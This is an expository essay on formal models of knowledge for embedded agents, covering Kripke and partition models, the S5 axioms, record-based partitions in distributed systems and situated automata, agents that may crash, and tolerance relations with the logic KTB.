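# Formal models of knowledge for agents that are part of the world they know

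## The standard model of knowledge and the agent it assumes

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its founding text, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On Hintikka's account, someone knows a thing when their information rules out every possible world in which it is false. Economists and game theorists have an equivalent model, which goes back to Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and computer scientists have used it since the 1980s. In the version that these fields mostly share, called the partition model, an agent's knowledge divides the possible worlds into cells that do not overlap. The agent cannot tell apart two worlds in the same cell, and it knows whatever holds throughout the cell it is in.

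People, animals and robots are embedded agents, meaning they are physical parts of the world they observe, model and act on. Their senses have limited precision, their memories have limited capacity and their reasoning takes time. The partition model leaves all of this out, but it may still describe the structure of their knowledge correctly. To find out, we have to examine the model's assumptions individually, because we can give up some and keep others.

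### Kripke models

The general framework is the Kripke model, which consists of a set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R and a valuation V. A world (or state) is a complete way things might be, including the state of the agent itself. We write wRv when the agent at world w cannot rule out world v. The valuation fixes which basic sentences are true at which worlds. The worlds accessible from w make up the agent's information set at w, written R(w).

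Take a caretaker who looks after a water tank on a roof. She cannot see the tank, but a lamp in her office is on whenever there is any water in it. Three worlds matter:

- w1: the tank is empty and she sees a dark lamp.
- w2: the tank is half full and she sees a bright lamp.
- w3: the tank is full and she sees a bright lamp.

The lamp lets her tell w1 from w2 and w3, but not w2 from w3. So R divides the three worlds into two cells, R(w1) = {w1} and R(w2) = R(w3) = {w2, w3}.

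The clause for knowledge, with "Kp" for "the agent knows that p", runs as follows:

> Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.

Suppose the tank is full. "There is water in the tank" is true at both w2 and w3, so the caretaker knows it. "The tank is full" is false at w2, so she does not know it, although it is true. The clause also applies to sentences about knowledge. She knows at both worlds that there is water, so at w3 she knows that she knows it. At both worlds she does not know whether the tank is full, so at w3 she knows that she does not know. Once the modeller has drawn R, everything the caretaker knows about her own knowledge follows, however many times "she knows that" is repeated.

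### Four axioms and why they give a partition

Logicians usually discuss the model in terms of a few axioms. The letter K here names both an axiom and the knowledge operator.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | Whoever knows p, and knows that p implies q, knows q. | None |
| T | Kp → p | Whatever someone knows is true. | Reflexive: wRw |
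| 4 | Kp → KKp | Whoever knows something knows that they know it (positive introspection, or KK). | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it (negative introspection). | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

For T, 4 and 5, the axiom holds for every choice of p and every valuation if and only if R meets the condition in the last column. When R fails the condition, it is easy to build a counterexample to the axiom. If some world w is not accessible from itself, let p be false at w and true everywhere else. Then Kp is true at w but p is not, so T fails. If wRv and vRu but not wRu, let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. Then the agent knows p at w but not at v, so at w it does not know that it knows p, and 4 fails. If wRv and wRu but not vRu, let p be false only at u. Then the agent does not know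 p at w but does know it at v, so at w it does not know that it does not know p, and 5 fails.

Axioms T and 5 are enough for a partition. Suppose R is reflexive and Euclidean, and suppose wRv. Reflexivity gives wRw. The Euclidean condition says that any two worlds accessible from w are accessible from each other, so wRv and wRw give vRw. Hence R is symmetric. Now suppose wRv and vRu. By symmetry vRw, so both w and u are accessible from v, and the Euclidean condition gives wRu. Hence R is also transitive. A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an equivalence relation, and its information sets are the cells of a partition. Every world lies in its own information set, and two information sets that share a world are identical. Axiom 4 follows from the other axioms. The logic with axioms K, T and 5, plus the rule that the agent knows every theorem, is called S5.

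A small lapse in reasoning can break the partition. Suppose the caretaker notices the lamp when it is on but draws no conclusion when it is dark. At w2 and w3 her information set is still {w2, w3}. At w1, however, she rules nothing out, so her information set is {w1, w2, w3}. This relation is reflexive and transitive, so T and 4 hold, but axiom 5 fails at w1. She does not know there that the tank has water in it, and she does not know that she does not know, because she cannot rule out w2, where she would know it. A more careful reasoner would think "if there were water I would be seeing a bright lamp" and recover the partition. Samet proved more generally, in a model that constructs worlds out of sets of propositions, that when agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, their information does not form a partition.

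Negative introspection has had opponents from the start. Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected 5 because he thought accessibility is not symmetric. A state in which the agent has learned more is possible for the agent as it is now, but once the agent has learned more, its present state is no longer possible for it. The chapter *Epistemic Logic* in the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* gives a different argument for the same conclusion. Someone who has hands and knows it can rule out being a handless brain in a vat, but a brain in a vat with the same experiences cannot rule out being the person with hands. The ordinary world is therefore accessible from the vat world, but not the other way round.

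A defender of partitions can reply that this argument uses a richer notion of knowledge than the model's. If the agent's experiences are all the information it has, the two worlds belong in one cell, and the person with hands does not know, in the model's sense, that they have hands. This reply is consistent, but it makes knowledge very hard to obtain. A caretaker whose lamp might come on through a short circuit would never learn from the lamp that there is water in the tank, unless the modeller leaves the short circuit out of W.

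### The same model in terms of events

Aumann described the partition model without any formal language. In place of sentences there are events, which are sets of worlds; the event that there is water in the tank is {w2, w3}. In place of a relation there is a partition, and P(w) stands for the cell that contains w. The agent knows an event E at w when E includes all of P(w). Halpern (2015), in *Why Bother With Syntax?*, writes this as an operator that turns events into events:

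> K(E) = {w : P(w) ⊆ E}

For the caretaker, K({w2, w3}) = {w2, w3}, so she knows there is water exactly when there is. K({w3}) is empty because there is no world in which she knows the tank is full. K({w1, w2}) = {w1}, so she knows the tank is not full only when it is empty.

This is the Kripke model again. Given a partition, let wRv hold whenever v is in P(w). Then R is an equivalence relation with R(w) = P(w). Conversely, the equivalence classes of any equivalence relation form the cells of a partition. The Kripke clause makes Kp true at w when p is true throughout R(w), and Aumann's definition puts w in K(E) when E contains all of P(w). If E is the set of worlds where p is true, the two conditions are the same. According to Halpern, the difference is that a Kripke structure is an Aumann structure together with an interpretation that assigns an event to each basic sentence. Some events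 may not correspond to any formula. If the only basic sentence is "there is water in the tank", no formula picks out {w3}, so the question of whether the caretaker knows that the tank is full cannot be expressed in the language.

The axioms carry over as well. T becomes K(E) ⊆ E, and 5 becomes the rule that the complement of K(E) lies inside K of that complement. Game theorists often treat the partition and the S5 operator as interchangeable, which is correct for operators that act on every set of worlds. *S5 knowledge without partitions* (Samet 2010) shows that an operator acting on only some sets of worlds can obey every S5 axiom even though no partition generates it. In one of the paper's examples, the worlds are the integers, and the events are the sets that can be built from the set of positive integers and the arithmetic sequences that run endlessly in both directions, such as the odd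 numbers. The agent knows an event when the true number belongs to some such sequence that lies wholly inside the event. The agent therefore knows the number's remainder on division by 2, by 3, by 4 and so on, and only one integer fits all these remainders. Any partition that generated this knowledge would have to put each integer in its own cell, and the agent would then know whether the number is positive. But no sequence that runs endlessly in both directions consists only of positive numbers, so the agent never knows that the number is positive.

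The difference between S5 and a partition matters less for physical agents. Samet's sufficient condition for a partition holds whenever there are only finitely many different events of the form K(E). This is always true of an agent with finitely many internal states whose knowledge depends only on those states. For such an agent, S5 and the partition are equivalent, so any doubts about the partition must be doubts about S5.

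### An agent inside its world

The term "embedded agency" comes from work on the foundations of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduced it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the environment that she is trying to understand and change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like her:

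- They have no well-defined input and output channels.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These features are related. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear which physical events count as the agent's outputs. An agent made of ordinary parts can study and rebuild those parts. A fully detailed model of the agent's environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about the world, let alone the large collection a Bayesian reasoner starts with.

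Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns probability to every computable environment but is not itself computable, so it has more computing power than anything it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains another agent that runs AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that AIXI considers. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent as one of its computations. It describes the agent's capabilities by its input-output behaviour, a finite string of symbols. This is more precise than Emmy's story, but it keeps a definite channel between agent and environment, which Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents lack.

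The fact that Emmy is small and lives inside her world does not by itself contradict the partition model. A Kripke model represents the agent only by the relation R, so neither Alexei nor Emmy appears in it. The worlds can include the agent's own body and memory, as the caretaker's worlds include what she sees. Aumann relied on this when he wrote that the full description of a state covers the manner in which information reaches the people in it. The agent also doesn't have to store W. The caretaker's knowledge has the structure of a partition even if she has never thought of the possibility that the tank is half full. If embedding causes problems for the model, it does so through one of four more specific assumptions.

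### Four assumptions

*Transitive indistinguishability.* If the agent cannot tell w from v, or v from u, then it cannot tell w from u. This holds for the lamp, because it is either on or off. It would fail for a gauge that the caretaker could read only to within one step. She would confuse empty with half full and half full with full, but never empty with full, so the relation would be only a tolerance relation.

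*Introspection.* The agent knows what it knows (axiom 4) and knows what it does not know (axiom 5). This assumption concerns what the agent can find out about itself, while the previous one concerns what its senses can distinguish. Only the Kripke clause for knowledge connects the two, by making axiom 4 hold exactly where R is transitive. Someone who rejected that clause could accept either assumption without the other.

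*Logical omniscience.* The agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, because if p is true throughout R(w), and q is true wherever p is, then q is true throughout R(w). A caretaker who knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem that follows from them. The usual defence, which the textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* adopts, is to read K as implicit knowledge, the information the agent has whether or not it has worked out what follows. On that reading the result is harmless, but the model no longer describes what the agent can use. The assumption causes another problem when the agent is part of what it knows about. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know what it is going to do. Its other options then have probability zero, and when it tries to calculate what would follow from them, it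 has to divide zero by zero.

In the standard model, W and R are written down by a modeller who stands outside the world, not by the agent. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, calls this the perfect external approach. The modeller knows the actual world and has access to everyone's mind, and the agents do not take the modeller into account. In Aucher's example, Yann and Alice are in a room with a coin in a closed box, and Alice looks inside while Yann is not paying attention. Alice knows how the coin lies in an outside observer's model, but not in the model that Yann would build. Yann's model is wrong, but someone in the room can only model the situation from their own point of view. Aucher adds that the difference between the two approaches can shrink when the modeller studies a single agent's state of mind, since an outsider's perfect model of that state amounts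 to the agent's own.

The outsider's choice of W also affects what the agent counts as knowing. *Knowing the Model* (2016) proposes to begin with worlds that are complete, consistent lists of sentences, including sentences about who knows what, and to derive the accessibility relation from these lists. The knowledge that a list attributes to an agent can then differ from the knowledge that the Kripke clause attributes to her. Suppose the modeller includes only the world w3, whose list contains "the caretaker does not know that the tank is full". The tank is full in every world of this model, so by the Kripke clause she knows that it is full. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* explains why one may treat the worlds and partitions as given and as common knowledge among the players by constructing them from the sentences of a formal language.

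A Kripke model does not need a partition. A modeller can let R be intransitive or asymmetric, and so avoid assuming transitive indistinguishability or either kind of introspection. Logical omniscience remains, because its proof uses no property of R and axiom K is valid for every relation. Halpern gives a small example. The sentence p is equivalent to "p and q, or p and not q", but an agent short of time might accept one and fail to recognise the other. Both sentences are true in the same worlds, so no operator on sets of worlds can distinguish knowing one from knowing the other. An outside modeller is also still needed to specify the relation. Evidence that an agent's discriminations are intransitive, or that it is ignorant of its own ignorance, therefore counts against partitions but not against Kripke models in general. Evidence that it misses consequences of what it knows counts against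 all Kripke models, unless the operator K stands only for implicit knowledge.

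## How a physical state sorts worlds into a partition

The strongest argument for the partition model starts from the agent's physical state. Whatever an agent has learned must make some difference to that state, such as the position of a needle or the contents of a memory. A record is the feature of the state that carries the agent's information about the world. Each world determines what the agent's record is, so the record is a function of the world. This function sorts worlds into cells, with two worlds in the same cell exactly when the agent has the same record in both.

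### The argument from records

Let r(w) be the agent's record in world w, and suppose the agent cannot tell two worlds apart exactly when its record is the same in both:

> wRv if and only if r(w) = r(v).

Then R is an equivalence relation because equality is. Every record equals itself; if r(w) = r(v), then r(v) = r(w); and if r(w) = r(v) and r(v) = r(u), then r(w) = r(u).

Each cell contains all the worlds that share a given record. The proof does not depend on how accurate the agent's senses are, how much it can remember or how well it reasons.

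Suppose the temperature is a whole number of degrees from 0 to 30, and a thermometer shows "cold" up to 9, "mild" from 10 to 19 and "hot" from 20. The three readings divide the worlds into three cells, and a reading of "mild" carries the information that the temperature is between 10 and 19.

If the sensor can be wrong by up to 2 degrees in either direction, the display may show "cold" or "mild" at 9 degrees, so the reading is no longer a function of the temperature. It is still a function of the world, because a complete world includes the reading. "9 degrees, display cold" and "9 degrees, display mild" are different worlds in different cells.

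| Reading | Temperatures in the cell, accurate sensor | Temperatures in the cell, errors of up to 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 to 9 | 0 to 11 |
| Mild | 10 to 19 | 8 to 21 |
| Hot | 20 to 30 | 18 to 30 |

The ranges in the last column overlap, but the cells do not, since each world has only one reading. Noise makes the readings less informative, but they still partition the worlds. Transitivity fails only for the relation between temperatures that can produce the same reading. Temperatures of 5 and 11 can both produce "cold", and 11 and 21 can both produce "mild", but no reading is possible at both 5 and 21. A defender of partitions can make the same argument about the caretaker's gauge, which she could read only to within one step, by saying that the worlds should include how the gauge looks to her as well as how much water is in the tank. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern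 (2018) builds worlds this way, from an objective state and a subjective state for each agent, to deal with a robot that tastes sugar in coffee.

### Runs and systems

Computer scientists use this construction to analyse distributed systems, in which processors coordinate by sending messages. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call a complete execution of the system a run, and a run together with a time a point. The points are the possible worlds. A processor's view at a point must be a function of what it has observed so far, and the processor knows whatever holds at every point where it has that view. Having the same view is an equivalence relation, so knowledge obeys S5. This is true even of a processor that has the same view at every point, in which case all the points form one cell and the processor knows only the facts that hold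 at all of them.

In the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the view is the processor's local state. In one example, a sender must get a single bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The receiver's local state is empty until the bit arrives, and from then on it is the bit. At every point where the receiver's state is 1, the sender's bit is 1, so the receiver knows the bit. When an acknowledgement comes back, the sender's state changes from "1" to "1, acknowledged". The receiver has the bit at every point where the sender is in that state, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. If the sender stops transmitting any earlier, the bit may never arrive. The designer's rule is therefore that the sender should keep sending until it knows that the receiver knows, which a machine can determine by checking for the acknowledgement.

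The designer's choice of view also determines what a processor can forget. If the view is its whole history, the processor forgets nothing, so at four o'clock it still knows that it once knew its clock showed three. If the view is its current local state, the processor can no longer tell apart two histories that lead to the same state. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, point out that an agent that never forgets needs unbounded memory in general, so a finite machine is the standard example of an agent that forgets. Limited memory makes the cells of the partition larger, but they still do not overlap.

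The same paper shows that a system's physical set-up can impose more laws on knowledge than S5 contains. For example, two robots, Alice and Bob, observe the weather, never forget anything and then exchange honest messages. Let p be "it is raining". S5 allows Alice to be unsure about p while knowing that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false. But if p were false, Bob could send the message "I don't know p", and Alice would work out that p is false. That is impossible, because two robots cannot discover the weather just by talking if neither knew anything about it beforehand. So p must be true, and since Alice can reason the same way, she knows p.

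The argument fails if p is "the line between Alice and Bob is working". Suppose Alice sends "Hello" and the message arrives. Bob now knows that the line works. Alice does not know that it works, but she does know that if it were dead, Bob could not tell this from her having sent nothing. This state of knowledge was impossible in the case of the weather. S5 is sound in both cases, but whether it is complete depends on how the fact affects the agents' communication.

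### Situated automata

Stanley Rosenschein arrived at the same definition of knowledge through robotics. His *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985) proposed the situated-automata approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment. Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly held instead that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence stating the fact, or if it can derive such a sentence from others. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, by Kaelbling and Rosenschein, states the definition for a single variable in the machine, which carries the information that p if p is true in every world state where the variable has its present value. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) observes that knowledge in this sense can satisfy S5 in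 a machine that stores no sentences.

The technical report *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) gives the example of a memory location that holds a validity bit and a whole number, which together give a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. The value (1, 14) carries the information that Fred is at least 14, while (0, 14) carries no information about him. If everyone aged 18 or over can vote in every world of the model, then (1, 18) also carries the information that Fred can vote, even if the machine has no symbol for voting. Infinitely many other facts follow from the same value, and the machine does not have to store any of them.

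In this scheme, a compiler does the reasoning before the machine runs. It combines what the machine's stored value means with what a new input means, derives what must be true one clock tick later, and chooses a new value to represent that. The result is a circuit that updates its state in constant time, although in the worst case it needs exponentially many components. If the initial value is correct and the inputs are accurate, then by induction every later value is correct too.

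The definition also applies to any part of a machine. Suppose one component computes its value from another's, and two different inputs give the same output. If one input carries the information that p and the other that q, the output carries only the information that p or q. The component that computes the output has a coarser partition than the one that supplies the input, but it still has one. The argument from records therefore does not depend on which part of the agent the modeller treats as the knower.

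### A rock on the moon

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, objects that the argument is so general that it would let a rock on the moon "know" whether it is in sunlight. The rock's temperature is a function of the world. If the rock gets above a certain temperature only in direct sunlight, then any cell in which it is that hot contains only worlds where it is in sunlight. Wolpert considers this absurd because a sentient agent that knows something can correctly answer questions about it, and a rock cannot answer questions. Partitions and Kripke models don't represent the ability to answer questions, so he bases his own theory on it.

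The computer scientists had already accepted the premise of this objection. Halpern and Moses note that a processor need not be aware of its knowledge or compute anything to obtain it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call the notion external, meaning that the system's designer uses it and the process itself cannot use it to answer questions. They can therefore reply that the rock carries information about sunlight without using it. The receiver in the bit example also carries information, but it acts on that information by sending an acknowledgement once the bit has arrived.

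This reply is good, but it weakens what the argument establishes about introspection. Whether a record guarantees an event E depends only on the record, so the answer is the same in any two worlds with the same record. Every record therefore carries the information of whether it guarantees E, and on this reading axioms 4 and 5 mean only that. They hold for the rock too, so their holding for an agent is no evidence that the agent can examine its own mind.

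Axiom 5 failed for the caretaker who draws no conclusion when her lamp is dark, because her information set contained every world she had not ruled out. If the set instead contains the worlds in which her eyes are in the same state, a dark lamp leaves only the world with the empty tank, and axiom 5 holds. The first relation describes what she has concluded and the second what she could have concluded. *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives a similar example, a father who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does take them, the actual world is not among those the father considers possible, so his accessibility relation is not even reflexive. The argument from records does not apply to this relation, because the relation depends on more than the father's information.

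### Who knows the map from worlds to records

The thermometer's "mild" reading means "between 8 and 21 degrees" only because the modeller left out every world in which the error exceeds 2 degrees. The thermometer doesn't record that limit. If the modeller allows errors of up to 5 degrees, "mild" means "between 5 and 24". If the modeller also allows for a display that sometimes sticks on "mild", the reading is compatible with every temperature. The instrument and its reading may be physically the same in all three cases. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out more generally that the information in a state depends on the constraints on the rest of the system, including how the agent acts. A state carries more information when the designer can take more for granted.

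This is not a problem for the designer, who knows the constraints. But an agent working out its own partition would need to know how its records correspond to the world, and it cannot check this without relying on other records. The modeller can include the agent's uncertainty about the correspondence in W by allowing some worlds where the maximum error is 2 degrees and others where it is 5. "Mild" then implies only that the temperature is between 5 and 24, which holds in both kinds of world. The result is still a partition, but the modeller has to choose which error limits to allow, and the agent's record need not contain those limits either.

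Many real sensors have no strict limit on their errors. If every reading is possible at every temperature, even with a tiny probability, then every cell of the partition contains every temperature. The partition is intact, but the thermometer never knows anything about the temperature, however reliable it is in practice. Rosenschein and Michal Irani responded to this kind of problem with a probabilistic version of the theory, which the 1990 report by Rosenschein and Kaelbling summarises. In the original theory, if two components each guarantee a condition, the pair guarantees both conditions, so a designer can build the components separately. The probabilistic version lacks this property, because a condition may be very likely given the state of one component but very unlikely given the states of both. Rosenschein and Irani therefore had designers specify probability bounds that remain stable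 when the components are combined.

### Agents that may be missing

The argument from records also requires the agent to have a record in every world. But physical agents can break down or be destroyed, and some worlds may not contain them. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (Goubault, Kniazev and Rajsbaum, 2023) studies the logic of processes that may crash. In terms of records, r(w) is undefined where the agent is dead, and wRv holds when r(w) and r(v) are both defined and equal. This relation is symmetric and transitive but not reflexive, because a world where the agent is dead is not accessible from any world, including itself. It is therefore a partial equivalence relation, which divides the worlds where the agent is alive into cells and leaves out the others.

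Suppose that in some worlds a fire destroys the thermometer, leaving its information set empty. No accessible world exists in which a proposition could be false, so the destroyed thermometer "knows" every proposition, including the false ones, and axiom T fails in those worlds. Axioms 4 and 5 still hold everywhere, because a relation that is symmetric and transitive is also Euclidean. The resulting logic, KB4, replaces T with a weaker axiom: if p is true, the agent knows that it does not know p to be false. When an agent is alive, all the worlds it cannot rule out are worlds in which it is alive, so its knowledge obeys T and it knows that it is alive.

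Researchers have handled dead agents in other ways. According to Goubault and colleagues, Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses gave every crashed processor a special local state, "fail". Every processor then has a record in every world and S5 holds again, but a crashed processor counts as knowing that it has crashed. Hans van Ditmarsch instead let formulas be undefined as well as true or false. Dead agents then no longer know everything, but the resulting logic does not satisfy axiom K, which holds in every Kripke model.

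## Indistinguishability without transitivity

In the argument from records, two worlds are indistinguishable only when the agent's record is exactly the same in both. A physical process that uses the record may be less precise. It may reliably distinguish a needle at 3 from one at 5, while noise keeps it from reliably distinguishing 3 from 4 or 4 from 5. If "indistinguishable" means "not reliably distinguishable", the relation between needle positions is not transitive. A defender of partitions would treat the noise as part of the world, as with the thermometer. The alternative is to accept the non-transitive relation as a correct description of what the agent cannot tell apart, and to see how much of the standard model still holds.

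A tolerance relation is any reflexive and symmetric relation. Every world is indistinguishable from itself, and if w is indistinguishable from v, then v is indistinguishable from w. The relation may or may not be transitive. If it is, it is an equivalence relation, so the partition model is a special case.

### Weights, coffee and the visual field

The idea is older than epistemic logic. Henri Poincaré took an example from experiments on sensation, in which a weight of 10 grams feels the same as one of 11 grams, and 11 grams feels the same as 12, but 10 grams feels lighter than 12. Sossinsky (1986), in *Tolerance Space Theory and Some Applications*, traces tolerance relations back to Poincaré's contrast between the real numbers, which he called the mathematical continuum, and measurable magnitudes, which he called the physical continuum. In the physical continuum, a can equal b and b can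 equal c without a equalling c, because small errors add up. Poincaré did not expect better instruments to change this, because even if a microscope separates two things that looked the same, a third turns up between them that looks the same as both.

Economists found the same pattern in preferences. Utility theory assumed that indifference is transitive, and Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a version without that assumption. In his example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If the first of 401 cups contains one cube and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the person will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

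Luce called the preference relation in such cases a semiorder. Write x ≻ y for "x is noticeably better than y". In the definition by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, which Suzuki gives, a semiorder meets three conditions:

- Nothing is noticeably better than itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any z, either w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

The last condition says that if w is noticeably better than x, and x is noticeably better than y, then any fourth item must be noticeably better or worse than at least one of w and y. Scott and Suppes proved that, on a finite set, these conditions hold exactly when each item x can be given a number u(x) such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, for a fixed positive threshold δ. The drinker is indifferent between x and y when neither is noticeably better, that is, when u(x) and u(y) differ by at most δ, so indifference is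 a tolerance relation.

Not every tolerance relation comes from a semiorder. Suppose a robot confuses a cup with each of a bowl, a vase and a jug, but never confuses those three with one another. No single scale with a fixed threshold can reproduce this, because two of the three would have to lie on the same side of the cup and within the threshold of it, which would put them within the threshold of each other.

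The mathematician E. C. Zeeman introduced the general notion of a tolerance space in the early 1960s, in work on the brain and visual perception. A tolerance space is a set with a tolerance relation on it. *Tolerance spaces* (2012) notes that the main idea was already in Poincaré's work, though Zeeman did not mention him. In an example from *Tolerance Automata* (Arbib, 1967), the set is the visual field, and the relation holds between any two points that the eye cannot separate. Zeeman extended such relations from points to patterns: two patterns are indistinguishable when every point of each is indistinguishable from some point of the other.

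Arbib applied the idea to machines by putting a tolerance relation on their internal states. In what he called a tolerance automaton, no single input can move the machine to a state outside the tolerance of its present one. Small differences between two starting states may still grow over time, so Arbib also defined a stricter class of machines, in which an input always takes two states within tolerance of each other to two states that are also within tolerance of each other. If two possible starting states of such a machine are within tolerance, then the same series of inputs, however long, will always take them to states within tolerance of each other.

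### Thresholds and overlapping information sets

A threshold on a distance always produces a tolerance relation. Let d(w, v) be the distance between two worlds in whatever the agent is trying to discriminate, and let ε be the threshold:

> wRv if and only if d(w, v) ≤ ε.

This relation is reflexive because d(w, w) = 0, and symmetric because d(w, v) = d(v, w). If wRv and vRu, the distance from w to u can be as large as 2ε, so wRu may not hold.

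Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, in *Tolerance Spaces and Approximative Representational Structures*, use thresholds of this kind for robots and software agents that have to combine noisy data. If two sources report 1.04 and 0.98 for the same quantity, the difference may be negligible in one application and dangerous in another, so an engineer or a learning algorithm has to set the threshold. One of their examples compares birds using a wingspan threshold of 5 centimetres. A rusty blackbird (36 cm) then matches a blue jay (41 cm), and a blue jay matches a gray jay (46 cm), but a rusty blackbird does not match a gray jay.

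Under a threshold, different information sets can overlap, unlike in the partition model. Let the worlds be the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and let the threshold be 1. Then R(4) = {3, 4, 5} and R(5) = {4, 5, 6}, which share 4 and 5. Every world still belongs to at least one information set, so the sets form a cover of W. Because of the overlaps, an agent can accept bets that each look favourable and still lose on average.

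Sossinsky points out that a cover also yields a tolerance relation, if we relate two points whenever some set in the cover contains both. The relation depends on the cover. The pairs {0, 1}, {1, 2} and so on up to {9, 10} give back the original relation, "differs by at most 1". The information sets give the wider relation "differs by at most 2", because both 4 and 6 belong to R(5), for example. An information set contains everything the agent might confuse with one particular world, and the agent may well be able to tell some of its members apart.

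### The logic KTB

The modal logic of reflexive and symmetric relations is KTB, which takes its name from its axioms. K and T are the same as in S5. B is the axiom that appeared in the logic of agents that may crash:

> p → K¬K¬p

If accessibility is symmetric, then whenever p is true, the agent knows that it does not know p to be false. Suppose p is true at w and v is any world accessible from w. By symmetry, w is accessible from v, so at v the agent cannot rule out w and therefore does not know that p is false. This holds at every v accessible from w, so at w the agent knows that it does not know p to be false.

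A symmetric Euclidean relation is transitive, as in the proof that T and 5 give a partition, so axioms 4 and 5 both fail when a tolerance relation is intransitive. Adding either axiom to KTB gives S5. The caretaker who drew no conclusion from a dark lamp lost only axiom 5, whereas an agent with an intransitive tolerance relation loses both kinds of introspection. Such an agent is still logically omniscient, like every agent in a Kripke model.

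In KTB, the agent still has some knowledge of its own ignorance, because B implies that if p is true, the agent knows that it does not know p to be false. This depends on the threshold being the same everywhere. Suppose a scale can be wrong by up to 10 per cent of the true weight, and let a weight v be accessible from w when v is within 10 per cent of w. At 110 grams the agent cannot rule out 99 grams, but at 99 grams it can rule out everything above 108.9 grams, including 110. The relation is not symmetric, so it is not a tolerance relation, and B fails. If the weight is 110 grams, "it weighs at least 110 grams" is true, but the agent cannot rule out 99 grams, at which it would know this to be false.

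### A line of eleven states

Suppose the caretaker's tank now has a gauge with levels from 0 to 10, which she can read only to within one step. Let p be "the level is safe", which is true at levels 0 to 7.

| Sentence | Levels at which it is true |
|---|---|
| p | 0 to 7 |
| Kp | 0 to 6 |
| KKp | 0 to 5 |
| p with seven K's in front | 0 |
| p with eight K's in front | None |
| ¬Kp | 7 to 10 |
| K¬Kp | 8 to 10 |

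At level 6 she cannot rule out 5 or 7, and both are safe, so she knows p, that the level is safe. At 7 she cannot rule out 8, which is unsafe, so she does not know p. Because she cannot rule out 7 when the level is 6, at 6 she knows p without knowing that she knows it. Each further K removes one more level from the top, so p preceded by seven Ks is true only at level 0. Adding an eighth K makes it false even there, because she cannot rule out level 1, where p holds with at most six.

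Negative introspection fails at level 7. She does not know there that the level is safe, but she also does not know that she does not know, because she cannot rule out level 6, where she would know. At level 8 she knows that she does not know, because the lowest level she considers possible is 7. For p, the introspection axioms fail only near the limit of safety, axiom 4 at level 6 and axiom 5 at level 7. Axiom B holds throughout. At level 7, for example, she knows that she has not ruled out safety, because she would know the level to be unsafe only at 9 and 10, and she can rule out both.

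Sossinsky's k-fold tolerance describes the general pattern. Two states are within the k-fold tolerance of each other when a chain of at most k steps connects them, with each step joining two states within the original tolerance. A sentence with k K's in front of it is true at w exactly when the sentence itself is true at every state within the k-fold tolerance of w. On the gauge, the caretaker has k levels of knowledge of p only if p is true for k steps in every direction. A more precise instrument allows more levels. If the gauge had ten times as many steps, with 0 to 70 safe, and the caretaker could read it to within one of the new steps, she would have seventy levels of knowledge at 0, but not seventy-one. Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge requires a margin for error, which leads to a similar loss of introspection.

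Bonnay and Égré, in *Vagueness and Introspection*, discuss a case with the same structure, in which someone judges from a distance which pens will fit in a box. They find the loss of introspection hard to accept. In their view, whether an observer knows that she knows a pen will fit should depend only on the pens she might confuse with this one, not on pens two steps away. They therefore changed the clause for K so that nested K's always refer back to the worlds accessible from the actual one. With their clause, the caretaker at level 6 knows that she knows, and at level 7 she knows that she does not know, although the relation between levels is still intransitive.

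### Turning a tolerance relation into a partition

One way to turn any tolerance relation into a partition is to put two states in the same cell whenever a chain of indistinguishable steps connects them. Arbib calls the cell containing a state the component of that state. On the gauge, a chain of single steps connects every level to every other, so the whole line is one component. An agent with this partition would know only what is true at every level. On a finite set of states, an agent with the original tolerance relation has Kp, KKp and so on without end exactly when p is true throughout the component it is in. On the gauge, the caretaker therefore cannot have all these iterations for any informative proposition.

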